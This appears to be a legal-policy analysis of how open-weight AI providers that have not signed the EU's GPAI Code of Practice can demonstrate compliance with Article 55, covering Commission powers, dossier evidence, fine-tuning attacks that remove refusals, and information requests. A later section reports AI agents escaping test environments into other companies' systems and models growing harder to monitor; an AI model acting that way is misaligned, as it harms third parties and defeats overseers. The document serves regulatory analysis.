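A gap analysis compares what a company does with each measure in the Code and explains the differences. Suppose a company has three outside groups test its model and searches the internet every month for altered copies, but has no systemic risk tiers. The first two practices resemble the Code's and need little explanation. The missing tiers are a gap, so the company has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It might answer that it never publishes a model that helps untrained people complete any step towards making a pathogen if they would fail that step without the model. This limit is similar to a tier because it describes an ability that testers can measure.

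The guidelines offer the gap analysis only as an example, so a company may explain how it complies in another way. But the officials who read the explanation know the Code well and will probably compare the company's measures with it themselves. A company that omits the gap analysis loses the chance to give its own reasons for the differences.

### The powers behind the requests

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the AI Office discusses a provider's practices with the provider. If they are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers, which come from four articles of the Act and also apply to signatories. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from how open weights work.

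| Article | What the Commission can do | What this means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It can learn about training data, tests and unpublished versions |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks | It can download the published version, but needs access to any others |
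| 93 | Request measures to comply or reduce risk, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can affect later versions and the official upload, but hardly any existing copies |
| 101 | Fine a provider for an infringement, or for refusing information, access or a requested measure | It works the same way as for hosted models |

Under Article 93, the Commission can request risk-reducing measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office needs the provider's cooperation to evaluate a hosted model, but it can evaluate an open-weight model with only hardware and skilled staff or outside experts. It could fine-tune the model itself and see how long the model keeps refusing harmful requests. A non-signatory should therefore assume that the Office can repeat the most important test in its dossier.

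The Office also has other sources of information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models.

Before using these powers, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A company that refuses to sign the voluntary Code could therefore still be bound by commitments about one of its models. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

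### A dossier for one open-weight model

The Act does not prescribe a format for demonstrating alternative means of compliance. A non-signatory could organise its documentation around the duties in Article 55 and use the Code as a benchmark for each. The last two columns are an interpretation of the Act and the Code, and the AI Office has not approved them.

| Duty in Article 55 | Benchmark in the Code | Evidence that could replace it | Hard to defend |
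|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Commitment 3, Appendix 3 | A worst-case fine-tuning study that states its budget, methods and scores, plus outside tests of the final weights | Tests of the refusing version only |
| Assess systemic risks | Commitments 2 to 4 | Scenarios that include people who download and alter the model, with limits set before the tests | Limits chosen after the results came in |
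| Mitigate systemic risks | Commitment 5 | Proof that dangerous abilities stay low under attack, or that a safeguard survives it | High refusal rates, or a licence that forbids misuse |
| Track and report serious incidents | Commitment 9 | A reporting address on the download page, searches for altered copies, and agreements with companies that host the model | A claim that private copies are nobody's concern |
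| Ensure cybersecurity | Commitment 6 | An independent audit that covers the weights before release and unpublished versions afterwards | Weak security because the weights will be public anyway |

A non-signatory probably has the most freedom in how it organises responsibility inside the company. Article 55 does not mention such organisation, but Commitment 8 of the Code requires four kinds of responsibility, which the European Commission report on that commitment lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, a board supervises, managers answer for particular risks, specialists advise and check the managers, and auditors examine whether the arrangement works. A laboratory with 60 employees could combine some of these roles and explain how it still gets an independent check. The report relies partly on the principle of proportionality to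 interpret the commitment.

A company could also replace risk tiers with an estimate of expected harm, or with a fixed list of capabilities and a commitment not to publish models that have them. Either could be adequate if someone outside the company can check the result. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, so the company would have to show how much the estimate changes when those assumptions change.

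### What to show about removable safeguards

Mitigation, as set out in the table, is likely to decide whether an open release is defensible. The Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to fine-tuning attacks. Article 55 requires only that a provider "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so a non-signatory could argue that refusal training is enough because most people never remove it.

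In the invented biology example, misuse attempts succeed 4% of the time with safeguards and 70% without them. If half of all attempts use an altered copy without safeguards, the overall success rate is 37%. The refusals help, roughly halving the rate from 70%, but 37% is still high for help with biological weapons. The company would also need evidence that only half of the attempts use an altered copy, and nobody can count attempts on private computers.

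The same company would have a much better case with the version trained on filtered data. That model scored 40 out of 100 after testers tried to restore the missing knowledge. In its dossier, the company could report the score, describe the attack, and explain why a model at 40 adds too little to a misuser's abilities to matter. An outside team that repeated the attack with its own data would strengthen the case considerably. The company would not have to use the Code's vocabulary.

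A non-signatory has not promised to hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, because that rule comes from Measure 4.2, not Article 55. It could therefore try to weigh benefits against risks. If a new open model would help 2,000 hospitals and laboratories, for example, that benefit might show that a very expensive safeguard would be disproportionate. The provider would still have to mitigate the risk, because the benefit does not reduce the danger from misuse.

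A non-signatory does not have to meet the conditions in Appendix 2, so it could compare its release with an existing open model that would not qualify as a safe reference. It would still have to explain why a small addition to the risk is adequate mitigation. The AI Office has told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only exceptionally, and it would have little reason to be more lenient with non-signatories.

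External testing is the gap most open to dispute. The Code normally requires independent evaluators. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A non-signatory could argue from this text that an excellent internal team is enough. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as calling the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. A company that uses only its own staff might persuade a court, but it should expect a dispute with the regulator first.

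### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also argue under Article 52 that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the Article 55 duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the threshold.

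A company should therefore test its model without waiting for the Commission's answer. If it notifies the Commission in March, publishes the weights in June and receives a rejection in July, it needed a defensible risk assessment from March. Without one, it may have published the model in breach of Article 55.

Because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, the argument has to rest on what the model can do. This may become easier to argue as the frontier advances, since a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is over the fixed threshold but might be well behind competitors that used ten times as much. For an open-weight model, the company should show the gap after fine-tuning and with good tools, since a downloader could use both to narrow it. A low average across many subjects would not help much if the model matched the leading models in biology or hacking.

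If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months later and must give new, detailed reasons. A successful argument helps an open-weight provider more than a good gap analysis does, because it ends the extra duties and, if the licence meets the Commission's criteria, can also restore the open-source exemption from documentation.

### A representative in the Union

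A non-EU company must appoint a representative in the EU before it places any model with systemic risk on the market, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and answers requests from the AI Office. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the Office why. The representative can do this properly only if it sees the important evidence, such as the results of the fine-tuning study.

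Mätzler lists appointing an authorised representative among the steps the AI Office expects providers to have completed. His firm has a commercial interest in this, but Article 54 leaves little doubt that the requirement applies to models with systemic risk.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because two news outlets reported the requests on 26 August.

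One of them, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, distinguishes two sets. The safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, to stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access outside evaluators get;
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
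- how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Reports disagree about how many companies received each set of requests. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both sets, across the United States, Europe and Asia. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received the safety requests and about 20 the copyright requests. Her figures fit Borak's total better than Euractiv's copyright count.

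She also confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so signing does not protect a company from formal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. A non-signatory that takes part in the informal dialogues may therefore avoid some formal requests.

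The known questions, especially those on theft and monitoring, suit hosted models better than open ones. The press accounts mention no question about whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. The full requests may contain one, because providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. With the requests, the Commission sent companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. A non-signatory could use that guidance as a benchmark alongside the Code.

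The Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Virkkunen says in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had replied by early November and that the Commission was analysing their answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not in itself establish that a company has broken the law.

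On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

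The accounts up to 2 December do not mention a fine, an evaluation under Article 92 or a public decision on any non-signatory's alternative means. The follow-up questions concern incidents during two signatories' own tests. For an open-weight company that has not signed the Code, the guidelines are therefore still a better indication of what the AI Office expects than its enforcement record.

### Meta

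Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in a LinkedIn post that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

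His second reason has some support in the text, as the example of external evaluators shows. His first reason for not signing is less convincing, because "adequate" is a vaguer standard than most of the Code's measures. Meta gained freedom to choose its methods, but it is less certain that the Commission will accept them.

Meta has still not signed the code. It did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked in August 2026 whether the Commission had contacted it. A gap analysis would go to the AI Office and does not have to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has supplied one.

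At least one of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B, is clearly above the threshold. Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Because Meta published the model in July 2024, before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that providers of such older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if this is not feasible, but must disclose and justify missing information. This helps Meta because it can no longer change the released copies, but it must still assess the risk.

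Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released on 10 August 2026, would have that extra time only if it came from the same large pre-training run as a model released before August 2025. If its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and Meta makes it available in the EU, the company already needs a full dossier. Without a public compute figure, outsiders can't tell whether Article 55 applies.

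Meta's Frontier AI Framework could supply part of a dossier. In the February 2025 version, Meta set risk levels for cyber-attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and committed not to release a model at the "high" level until it had reduced the risk. That version did not cover loss of control or large-scale manipulation, two of the Code's four specified risks, so Meta would have to explain their omission in any gap analysis based on it.

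Another option is to keep a model off the EU market. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. It would have to prepare the dossier with much less knowledge of how the model was made than the developer has.

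### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai all publish weights, and none has signed the Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the current list of signatories, and Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai were not on the first list, which the European Commission (2025) published that August.

These companies do not necessarily owe the AI Office a safety dossier. Their technical reports give enough information to estimate the pre-training compute of their main open models from 2025, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

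| Company and model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 48% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 44% |
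| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 24% |

All five models were well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though later training would add some compute. Newer models may have crossed it, or the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A model that uses 60 billion parameters per token would reach the threshold after about 28 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for the models in this table.

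For a model outside the class, the licence matters more than the Code. A model that Z.ai publishes under the permissive MIT licence should qualify for the open-source exemption. Moonshot's position is less certain, because its modified MIT licence requires very large products to display the name Kimi K2. The Commission allows attribution requirements but not user thresholds, and this term combines the two.

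These estimates depend on what the companies disclose. According to Uuk, several organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers have signed an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about compute. They also want the AI Office to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. The Office can check an open-weight model's abilities directly, but it cannot tell from the published file how long training took.

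The Commission has not named the Chinese companies that received requests, but all recipients have answered, so at least some Chinese developers are cooperating to that extent. A fine would be harder to enforce against a company with no offices, customers or assets in the EU.

### Does the voluntary Code become binding in practice?

Critics can argue that a company gains little by refusing the Code if it then has to explain every departure from it. The Commission's guidelines recommend a comparison with the Code, the AI Office asks about the subjects the Code covers, and officials trained on the Code's measures assess the answers. The guidelines are not binding either, but Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls them a de facto standard for compliance. On this view, the Commission now judges Meta's compliance with the law against a text that went beyond the law and that Meta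 refused to sign.

The August requests give this some support. According to Mätzler, the Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply "with its three chapters another way". If that is accurate, the Office now measures companies against the Code's chapters, not only the articles of the Act. Virkkunen's description of external testing as a legal obligation also supports this reading. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she adds that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This resembles a rule that is in Measure 4.2 but not in Article 55.

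Legally, a departure from the Code is not an infringement, so a company that replaces risk tiers with another sound method has not broken the law by doing so. The Court of Justice can also reject the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

The AI Office also has practical reasons to use the Code as a benchmark for providers that have not signed. Terms such as "state of the art" and "mitigate" are so broad that a regulator needs some standard for applying them, and without a public one it would use a private one. Companies helped draft the Code and can read it before deciding how to depart from it. Signatories would also have reason to complain if their competitors could satisfy the Office with a few pages. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will shape whether companies treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary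 gesture.

The objection is largely right about procedure. Few companies will want to risk a court case over whether they need outside evaluators or a written risk framework, so even those that refused to sign the Code will probably follow it on these matters. The objection is weaker on the question that matters most for open weights, because the Code does not set a maximum risk or a required resistance to fine-tuning that any provider could be held to. A non-signatory that publishes a model with dangerous abilities and easily removable refusals has a problem under Article 55 itself, because it has to show what still mitigates the risk after someone removes the refusals.
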